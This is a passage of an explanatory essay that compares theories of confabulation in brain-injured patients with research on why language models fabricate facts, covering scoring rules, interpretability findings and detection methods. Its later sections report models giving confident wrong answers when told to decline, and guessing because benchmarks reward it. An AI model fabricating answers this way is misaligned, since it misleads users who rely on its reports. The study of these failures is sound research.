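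Moscovitch leaves some room for gap-filling. He calls Henry's "4 months" a primary confabulation and the adoption story a secondary one, which Henry needed to reconcile the first with having grown-up children. A wish to fill gaps may explain the adoption story, but not why Henry said "4 months" when he could have said that he didn't remember.

The fake questions rule out what Schnider and colleagues call an "indiscriminate" tendency to fill gaps, but patients could still fill only the gaps they feel they ought not to have. A man might well be embarrassed at not knowing how long he has been married, but nobody is embarrassed at not having heard of Premont. Against this selective version, Moscovitch observes that most of his brain-injured patients were too indifferent to their condition to need protection from it. Henry laughed when the interviewer pointed out that his answers were absurd.

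The test also included only five spontaneous confabulators. They answered 3.2 fake questions on average, compared with 0.8 for healthy people, and five patients are too few to show that this difference is due to chance.

Nahum and colleagues later found some support for gap-filling. Patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers to the main questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers concluded that some momentary confabulations probably reflect a tendency to fill gaps. But the correlation depends heavily on one man. Fifteen patients were asked both sets of questions, and only four answered any of the fake ones. The man who believed he was a spy had the highest score on both. Without him, the correlation recalculated from their table of individual scores falls to about 0.3, which could easily be chance in a group of 14.

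*Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing explanations, calls the early gap-filling models outdated. That is fair if the models are meant to explain confabulation in general, but gap-filling may still contribute in some patients.

### A failed search and a failed check

Moscovitch's own theory distinguishes two ways of remembering. The answer to "Where is Paris?" usually comes to mind automatically, but answering "When were you last in Paris?" requires a search. One thinks of holidays, jobs and companions, arrives at a possible answer, and checks it against everything else one knows. He calls this strategic retrieval and believes it depends on the frontal lobes.

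On this theory, both the search and the check are faulty in confabulating patients. If the search finds nothing, the patient gives no answer. If it finds a wrong answer, the check fails to stop it, and the patient states it as fact. This explains why omissions and confabulations occur in the same person, and why the Toronto patient gave wrong answers about half-familiar places. A completely unfamiliar name brought nothing to mind that he could mistake for an answer.

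The theory predicts that patients will also confabulate about general knowledge if the question requires a search. Moscovitch tested this by giving people single words and asking them to describe an event from their own life or from history. One patient, given the word "Queen", mentioned Queen Victoria and said that Canada has a holiday in her honour because she once didn't want to go to school. Another, given "Assassination", described a shooting contest between David and Goliath, rifle against slingshot, in which Goliath died by accident.

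Two confabulating patients scored an average of 6 points out of 36 on the historical words before prompting. Three patients who had memory loss but not the confabulating patients' frontal damage scored about 22, and healthy people scored 24. The confabulating patients also produced 11.5 confabulations on average, compared with 3.6 for the other patients and 0.7 for healthy people. Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues later found a similar effect when they asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Confabulators got more details wrong.

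Nahum and colleagues found independent evidence linking momentary confabulation to frontal control. Their patients took a pencil-and-paper test of switching between two sequences, a skill that draws on frontal control. The extra time they needed to switch accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers to the questionnaire.

The main objection concerns patients who act on their confabulations. If poor frontal control were the cause, these patients should do worse on tests of frontal control than other patients with equally bad memories, but Schnider and colleagues found no significant difference on any such test. Moscovitch can reply that the standard tests measure the outer part of the frontal lobes, while confabulation comes from damage to the lower, inner part. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. He also concedes that he had to explain one case after the fact.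 That patient had normal recall, apart from many false additions, but poor recognition, whereas he had found the reverse in most other patients.

### A failure to tell now from then

Schnider's theory is about patients who act on their confabulations, and it grew out of a simple test. In the original version, a patient sees 80 different drawings of ordinary objects, one at a time on a screen. Eight of them appear six times each and the other 72 only once, for a total of 120 showings. Each time, the patient says whether the drawing has already appeared in this series. This is a plain test of memory, because any drawing that looks familiar must be a repeat.

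About an hour later the patient does the task again, with the same drawings in a new order and a different eight repeated. The examiner tells the patient to forget the first series and report only repeats within this one. Because every drawing now looks familiar, the patient has to sense whether it is familiar from a moment ago or from an hour ago.

The score is the increase in false alarms, relative to correct detections:

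(false alarms ÷ hits in the second series) − (false alarms ÷ hits in the first series)

For example, a patient who has 30 hits in each series, with 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second, would score 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. Healthy people, and patients with memory loss who don't confuse reality in this way, usually score below 0.3.

In the 1996 study, every spontaneous confabulator who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. Some of them had done as well as healthy people in the first series, so their trouble was not in storing what they saw. This is also a problem for the gap-filling theory, because it means a patient can confabulate without having lost the ability to form memories.

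*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* explains the result by a fast, automatic filter in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eye sockets. This area signals when a memory that comes to mind has nothing to do with the present. Without that signal, an old habit feels like a current duty. The retired psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions to see patients used to have patients. As Schnider (2003) puts it, such stories seem invented but always contain elements of true events.

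Several kinds of evidence fit this account. Scalp recordings from healthy people show a distinctive response to the critical drawings after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the brain activity that goes with recognising them. In a difficult version of the test, healthy volunteers made more false alarms after taking L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. As patients recovered, their test scores improved along with their grasp of reality.

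Schnider's group also measured the supposed mechanism another way. Patients had to guess which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several rounds and then moved to the other. Patients who acted on their confabulations stuck with the old face after 74% of these moves, and the other patients after 24%. Using this error rate and the patients' memory for a word list, the group correctly classified all ten patients who acted on their confabulations and 89% of the rest.

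This theory has the strongest experimental support of any theory of confabulation, but it explains the narrowest range of cases. The filter has nothing to do with intrusions, and Nahum and colleagues found that its failure is only one of several likely causes of momentary confabulation. The man who believed he was a spy failed both tests, but he also failed nearly every other test. A broken filter is also not enough to make someone confabulate. A few patients fail Schnider's tests and try to leave the hospital, but tell no false stories because they hardly speak.

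Gilboa and colleagues also questioned how well the drawings test picks out these patients. Nahum and colleagues accept that the test may be unreliable on its own if researchers ignore how severe the memory loss is. Their results separated the groups less clearly than the 1996 results did. The average scores were 0.52 and 0.18, but scores varied widely within each group.

### A disturbed sense of personal time

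The neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba objects to treating confabulation as a memory disorder, because his patients are wrong about their present and future as well as their past. One patient said he had to go shopping for clothes and tried to leave his room, believing a taxi was waiting downstairs.

Dalla Barba and La Corte explain confabulation by distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. Knowing consciousness deals with impersonal facts, such as who is president. Temporal consciousness places events in one's own past, present or future, and normally picks out a particular event, such as last Tuesday's dinner, rather than dinners in general. In confabulation, temporal consciousness still operates but malfunctions, so patients mistake a habit or a repeated event for a particular occasion. When a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome how her illness had begun, she said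 that she had a sore throat, that she could not go to school and that her mother called the doctor, which would be a sensible answer from a child. In the patients whom Dalla Barba's group has studied, such "habits confabulations" were by far the most common type, and bizarre stories made up less than 5% of confabulations.

The group measures this with the Confabulation Battery, the longer test taken by the woman with the imaginary journeys. It has 165 questions in 11 sets of 15. Three sets are about the patient's own past, present circumstances and plans. Six cover factual knowledge, from word meanings and history to facts about the patient and expectations about the wider world. In the last two, the right answer is "I don't know". Examiners score each answer as correct, confabulated, otherwise wrong, or "I don't know". Twenty patients with various brain injuries confabulated about their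 past, present and future, as one would expect if temporal consciousness is disturbed.

Dalla Barba and La Corte also hold that temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories. They argue that a patient who has lost both hippocampi loses personal time altogether and cannot confabulate. They cite as support a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus.

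*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* flatly denies this and reports that some confabulating patients have had extensive hippocampal damage. One of Nahum and colleagues' patients was a 39-year-old woman who acted on her confabulations. Encephalitis had damaged her orbitofrontal cortex and the inner temporal lobes on both sides. The disagreement may be about how much of the hippocampus has to survive, since Dalla Barba and La Corte allow that a partly damaged one can still produce confabulations.

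Belli and colleagues' patient fits the theory only partly. Three of her five confabulations were about her own past and two were about general knowledge, and only two of the five could count as habits. Moscovitch's patients, who gave confused histories of Victoria and Goliath, are a bigger problem for the theory. He suspects that confabulation only seems to favour personal memories because questions about them require more searching. By his count, at least 12 of Dalla Barba's 15 questions about personal memories asked about time in some way, compared with three of those about general knowledge.

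### Do patients confabulate what they would like to be true?

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues asked why patients tell one false story and not another. They found that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth. In experiments that varied the relevance of the material, the distortions also tended to flatter the patient, and neither memory loss nor poor frontal control accounted for them. Fotopoulou proposes that the damage releases emotional associations that the brain normally suppresses. This is compatible with most of the other theories, because a faulty check on memories could let wrong ones through while the patient's wishes make some of them more likely to come up.

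There are clear counterexamples, however. One of Nahum and colleagues' patients believed that his wife and daughter had just died and that he had to arrange their funeral, although both regularly visited him in hospital. Other researchers have also recorded dark confabulations.

In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) tested whether emotion affects Schnider's filter. They gave 19 healthy people a version of his test with pleasant and neutral photographs. In the second series, people correctly rejected 96.2% of the pleasant photographs and 96.7% of the neutral ones on their first appearance, and the brain response typical of the filter was equally strong for both. Liverani and colleagues add that patients who act on their confabulations mostly think of business meetings and family duties, which don't seem like wishful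 thinking.

The experiment shows that pleasant content does not get past a healthy filter more easily. It leaves open whether wishes affect which memories come to mind in the first place, or what happens once the filter is damaged. So Fotopoulou's proposal is still a reasonable account of a bias in some confabulations, though it doesn't explain why patients confabulate at all.

### What researchers still disagree about

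El Haj, Colombel and colleagues (2020) write in *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* that there is no consensus on what causes confabulation, or even on how to define and classify it. Part of the difficulty is that the theories often make the same predictions. El Haj and a colleague found that patients with Alzheimer's disease who confabulated spontaneously were also more confused about time. The review cites this as support for both Dalla Barba's theory and Schnider's.

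It is also unclear whether confabulation requires patients to be unaware of their condition. Moscovitch lists unawareness among its typical features. But Belli and colleagues describe a second patient with Alzheimer's disease, an office worker in his late fifties, who knew that his memory was failing. He answered all 165 questions of the Confabulation Battery correctly, yet he told people that his sister was stealing from his house and that his wife gave him sleeping pills so that she could see her lover. His doctors considered calling these beliefs delusions but decided on confabulation, partly because he seemed worried rather than angry and partly because the stories had some basis in fact. His sister did look after the house and probably moved things, and his wife filed for divorce soon after he fell ill.

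The best-explained form of confabulation is the one in which patients act on what they believe. When most people compare chatbots with patients, they have in mind momentary confabulation, in which a patient gives a false answer to a question. Nahum and colleagues found three partial causes of momentary confabulation but no general one.

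## What happens when a model invents a fact, and which such errors do researchers call confabulation?

A model's fabricated answers are easier to study than a patient's confabulations because researchers can examine the training procedure, ask the model the same question hundreds of times and change the network's activity while it answers. They need to explain both why the model lacks the right answer and why it answers anyway.

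### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. A model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents, but it would then be bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimizes for.

The proof treats the language model as a judge of statements. Suppose there is a set V of valid statements and a set E of plausible errors. Someone shows the model a mixture, half of it true statements of the kind found in the training text and half random errors. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Some of these verdicts will be wrong, and the share of wrong verdicts sets a minimum for how often the same model generates errors:

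error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and their share of real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

For birthdays, the middle term is small too. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the training text gives no clue to somebody's birthday, the verdicts on it are no better than chance, so half are wrong. The minimum error rate is then 1 − 0.005 − δ, close to the 364/365 error rate of random guessing.

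Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species new to her collection is then roughly 20%. Likewise, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, called the "singleton rate", indicates how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not involve the birthdays that appeared once, since those are used only to estimate how many others are absent.

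The full theorem subtracts a few corrections from the singleton rate. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it is below 8%, so the theorem's bound is much weaker for small data sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate.

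Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They pointed out that a model that gives every string of text some probability will sometimes produce a falsehood, so the useful question is how often. The newer theorem also covers prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

The account explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, which appear many times in the training text, but are more likely to get an ordinary person's birthday wrong, which may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relation between errors, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training text.

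Invented references fit this explanation less well. Publications tend to appear in several places, such as the author's web page, a CV and other people's bibliographies, so few should appear only once. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles with dates from 2002 to 2007, and every title and year was wrong.

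Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to another cause, a model that represents the facts badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They illustrate this kind of failure with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model could not reliably predict whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because it did not use the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence. On an even mix of the two, it would be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" seems similar, since the company's reasoning model R1 spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the count right.

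This second cause makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so if models fabricate more facts than the singleton rate predicts, one can always attribute the excess to the network.

### Scores that reward guessing

Even so, fabricated answers are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never fabricates anything because it has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ is large and the formula's minimum disappears. Training after the first stage could therefore remove many fabricated answers by making the model abstain more often.

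Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use for the fact that models still invent facts. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Students guess for the same reason in exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

Penalties for wrong answers change the expected score for answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p).

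| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Answering pays only when p is above 75%. In general, with a penalty of L points, it pays when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.)

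Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, with 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly fabricated answer.

Arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score on such tests. It is harder to show that the tests cause models to guess. The explanation is plausible, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores. But OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, so the tests don't force companies to release only models that guess.

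A second experiment with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini separates a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini again had slightly more right answers, 20.6% against 16.0%, and far more wrong ones. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It had been less accurate without this instruction mostly because it had declined to guess.

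GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it was free to abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than 6 percentage points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Something in the model evidently distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, though not very precisely.

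The researchers also gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But when the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time.

This result is hard to explain by incentives alone. A test-taker that knows the scoring rule and judges its chances correctly can always score at least zero by abstaining. These models either misjudged their chances or did not use the information they had about them. Perhaps years of optimisation for ordinary tests produced a habit of answering that one sentence in a prompt can't undo. The scoring rule also does not explain how a model answers one question and declines another.

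### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for an answer in the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke this activity down into "features", patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable topic or function, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others. To test a suspected connection, they turned a feature up or down and observed whether the output changed.

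The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default. A user's question activated features that promoted replies such as "I don't know". If the question was about a well-known person, features that respond to familiar names suppressed the first group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up, it replied that it could not identify him. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

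This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition by other people. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, so the model produced a likely title even though it could not recall one of his papers.

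Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Google's Gemma models for films, songs, cities and athletes. When they strengthened the signal that marks a name as unknown, the model declined questions about well-known names. Strengthening the signal for known names made it invent facts about unknown ones.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the suspected cause changed the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues worked with a simplified copy of the network and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A few well-understood examples also cannot show what share of fabricated answers arises this way.

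The statistical and internal accounts are compatible and explain different steps. If the training text contains no birthday for Kalai, DeepSeek-V3 had no date to draw on. A signal that his name was familiar could explain why it gave a date anyway. Nobody has traced that answer, so its cause may have been different.

### Wrong answers that change

Some computer scientists use "confabulation" as a technical term to separate certain fabricated answers from the rest. The best-known definition comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and two colleagues at Oxford published in 2024. It covers wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In the paper's example, a model answers the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib more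 than once. It sometimes gives the correct answer, a mutation called KRAS G12C, and sometimes another mutation, G12D.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors from confabulation if a model repeats them consistently because its training text contained them. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model "lies" to obtain a reward. They think these have different causes and need different remedies.

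Their method of finding confabulations begins by sampling about ten answers to the same question. Differences in wording should not count, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. A second language model therefore compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The spread of answers over these groups is the semantic entropy:

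SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

In this formula, x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in that group. The sum runs over all the groups. A user who cannot see the model's probabilities can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead.

If seven of ten answers about sotorasib name G12C and three name G12D, the semantic entropy, using natural logarithms, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten named G12C, it would be 0. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday give ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

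One real example in the paper concerns the function of STARD10, a protein that transports fats. Meta's Llama 2 model gave a series of fluent, specific answers that all disagreed with one another, linking the protein in turn to a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, the exchange of genes between chromosomes, and the breakdown of fats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored about 70%, and chance would score 50%. These scores count every kind of wrong answer. The researchers infer from the result that arbitrary errors are a major part of all errors, which is reasonable for the older models they tested.

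The method can also raise false alarms. It flagged answers about the launch of a British television service because some gave only the year and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. It measures only whether the answers vary, so if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero.

Others have adopted this definition. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats conflicting answers to a repeated question as evidence that the model has no stable "belief". That interpretation goes beyond the measurement, which shows only that the model's probability is spread over several answers.

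### Wrong answers that no rewording corrects

Two years later, Gal co-wrote another paper that gave the word nearly the opposite emphasis. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist however one asks the question.

They first examined how other researchers use "hallucination". They collected 91 papers on text models from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with the word in the title. The definitions varied widely:

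| What "hallucination" means | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| A confident error | 35% |
| Output that is unfaithful to a given source | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination. Twenty-three thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said their own work had done so. Asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model lacking knowledge and misapplying it. The survey is small, but it suggests that researchers contribute to the confusion even though they know about it.

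Kim and colleagues propose a test based on that last distinction. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If no version does, but the model expresses doubt at least once, they classify the result as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

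The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two". They know that Noah built the ark but fail to use that knowledge.

To compare the two definitions of confabulation, suppose a bridge opened in 1931 and three models get the year wrong when a researcher first asks. The researcher then asks each model many more times, in the same words and in different ones, and none of them ever expresses doubt.

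| Answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| 1928, 1934, 1940 and other years, but never 1931 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes 1928 and sometimes 1931 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Only the second model gets the same label under each definition. The sotorasib example belongs in the third row because the model sometimes gives the correct mutation. So the example is not a confabulation by the later test, even though Farquhar and colleagues used it to introduce confabulation.

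Both groups use the word for errors that they trace to missing knowledge, but they disagree about how to recognise them. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model that lacks the knowledge to give varying answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday, while Kim and colleagues expect it to keep failing. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither test proves that knowledge is missing. The model that always answers 1928 may have been trained on an unreliable guidebook that gives that date. De Boer and colleagues would call that model misinformed, and it would be odd to describe its error as a gap in memory.

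Kim and colleagues justify using the term by citing the clinical theory that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. The experiments with Princess Lolita and Premont did much to weaken that theory, at least as a general explanation. But Kim and colleagues' test doesn't depend on the theory and would work just as well under another name.

A model can also pass the test by luck. The full version combines 30 paraphrases, at least three instructions and five sampling settings, for at least 450 attempts. A model that picked a birthday at random each time would have about a 71% chance of hitting the right date at least once in 450 attempts, and the date would then be counted as accessible knowledge. With the ten paraphrases that Kim and colleagues recommend for ordinary use, that chance falls to about 3%. But if a question has only a few plausible answers, ten random guesses will usually include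 the right one.

Among the errors that Kim and colleagues classed as semantic illusions, one model typically answered only 17% of a question's paraphrases correctly, and the other only 13%. Some of these correct answers may reflect real knowledge that most wordings failed to bring out, while others may be guesses among half a dozen plausible candidates. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on how many paraphrases one tries, and that trying more can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but never the reverse.

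### What the re-asking test found

Kim and colleagues applied their categories to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from SimpleQA and a trivia test. They first asked the models only for an answer, then added a version of the prompt with an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Category | Answer-only instructions | With the "I don't know" instruction added |
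|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The extra instruction moved nearly all the confabulations into the category of expressed uncertainty. This is partly due to the definition, since one expression of doubt in any version changes the label. But the share of semantic illusions hardly changed, so the models must have had some information about which answers were doubtful. This fits the idea that models can hold back an answer but often don't, and it suggests that whether an answer counts as a "confabulation" in this sense depends almost as much on the instructions as on the model.

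Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on estimates of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that supply outside information corrected more of the confabulations, about 20%, though they too did better on semantic illusions.

One could object that this is true by definition, since confabulations are defined as the errors that no rewording fixes. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the difference also appears for methods that never reword anything. This is only partly convincing, because a semantic illusion is by definition an error on a question that the model sometimes answers correctly, so almost any change has some chance of correcting it. The result for outside information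 is more interesting, because a good document ought to help even a model that has not learned the answer. But confabulations may also cluster on obscure questions, for which good documents are harder to find.

The results for detection are less clear. The seven methods based on uncertainty missed about a third of both kinds of error under the answer-only instructions. With the "I don't know" instruction added, they missed half of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions, but the methods varied so much that these averages should not carry much weight. More consistently, the methods gave their highest scores to replies classed as expressing uncertainty. A detector can therefore look good by flagging answers that already express doubt, where users need it least.

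Kim and colleagues also found that methods based on doubt expressed in words were best at detecting expressed uncertainty, while methods based on signals from inside the network were best at detecting confabulations. A confidently worded answer shows the reader no sign of doubt, but the network's internal activity may still differ. The features for familiar names that Lindsey and colleagues found could be one such difference, though Kim and colleagues did not test for them.

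### Wrong answers in the wrong vocabulary

A third definition, from Marín's *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), classifies a single answer by its position in an embedding space and doesn't consider repetition or rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program called an encoder assigns to a piece of text, and it can be pictured as a point on a sphere. Because of its training, the encoder places texts with similar vocabulary and subject matter close together.

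For each question, Marín imagines a "plausibility region" on the sphere that contains the answers with the same kinds of words, names and sentence structure as a well-founded answer. Marín calls an answer outside this region a confabulation, such as one that describes an invented institution or mechanism. A false answer inside the region is a "factual error within frame". "Sydney" is such an error when someone asks for the capital of Australia, because it is the same sort of answer as "Canberra" and the encoder places the two close together.

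By this definition, "03-07" is presumably not a confabulation, because it is a date in the format the question requested. Farquhar and colleagues would count it as one, because the model gave a different wrong date each time. Kim and colleagues would too, provided no rewording of the question produced the right date or an expression of doubt.

To detect confabulations, Marín takes the direction from each question to its answer on the sphere and compares it with the average direction for verified pairs of questions and answers. His test set has 212 pairs of true and false answers. One person without expert knowledge wrote all the false answers from memory, which Marín calls "provoked confabulation", citing Moscovitch's clinical work. Unlike Henry, that person was bluffing at someone's request. Marín avoided falsehoods written by a language model because they may carry traces of the instruction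 to write something false.

The material doesn't fit Marín's definition very well either. One false answer explains the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way of correcting how proteins fold. It uses words from another part of biology, so it is some distance from the true answer. But another false answer, about an American retirement account, invents a 15% tax on withdrawals and uses only financial vocabulary. Marín calls this a confabulation too, although he says it is close to the true answer, which should make it an error within frame.

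The method is practical because it needs only the question and one answer. A company that rents access to another firm's model may have nothing else to work with, and asking every question ten times is expensive. But Marín himself predicts that the method cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when both use the same vocabulary, as they do with most wrong dates, names and numbers.

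## Do findings on confabulating patients predict what models get wrong?

Computer scientists disagree about which fabricated answers to call confabulations, but comparing models with patients doesn't require an agreed definition. Neurologists know a fair amount about when patients confabulate, what their false stories contain and what makes them stop. If models go wrong in a similar way, some of these findings should hold for models too. A match should count in favour of the comparison only if nobody could have foreseen it from how developers train models. Matches are also easy to find in hindsight, because anyone looking for them today already knows a lot about how models behave.

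### Saying "I don't know"

Confabulating patients often admit that they don't know, as most did when Schnider's group asked them about Princess Lolita and Premont. If models resembled these patients, they would usually decline to answer when they didn't know.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of hard factual questions. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were too easy or ambiguous. The model cannot search the web, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

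A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. From these grades the company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Of the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined, the rate is the share it answered falsely. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that gets none right, answers five wrongly and declines 95 has a rate of 5%.

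In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, and corrected some faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The results for Google's and Anthropic's models come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for OpenAI's newest model from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

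| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 65% or more | about 20% or less |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, Argon got 48% right, which leaves 52%, and 4% of 52% is about 2%. The percentages for Claude Opus 5.5 come from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The limits for GPT-6.2 Astra come from its rank, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

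All four models had the same instruction to decline when unsure. Argon followed it nearly every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to more than half the questions it could not answer correctly. The finding that patients often admit ignorance therefore fits Argon but not GPT-6.2 Astra, and it doesn't help predict which models will admit ignorance. The statistical account at least explains why the rates can differ so much, because a model's readiness to guess depends on how its training scores wrong answers.

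The treatment trial by Triviño and colleagues provides data for a similar rate in patients. Ten of the patients tried to recall material they had just seen, heard or imagined. On average, they produced 30.0 confabulations and gave no answer 26.3 times. Confabulations therefore made up 53% of the confabulations and missing answers combined, which is between the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

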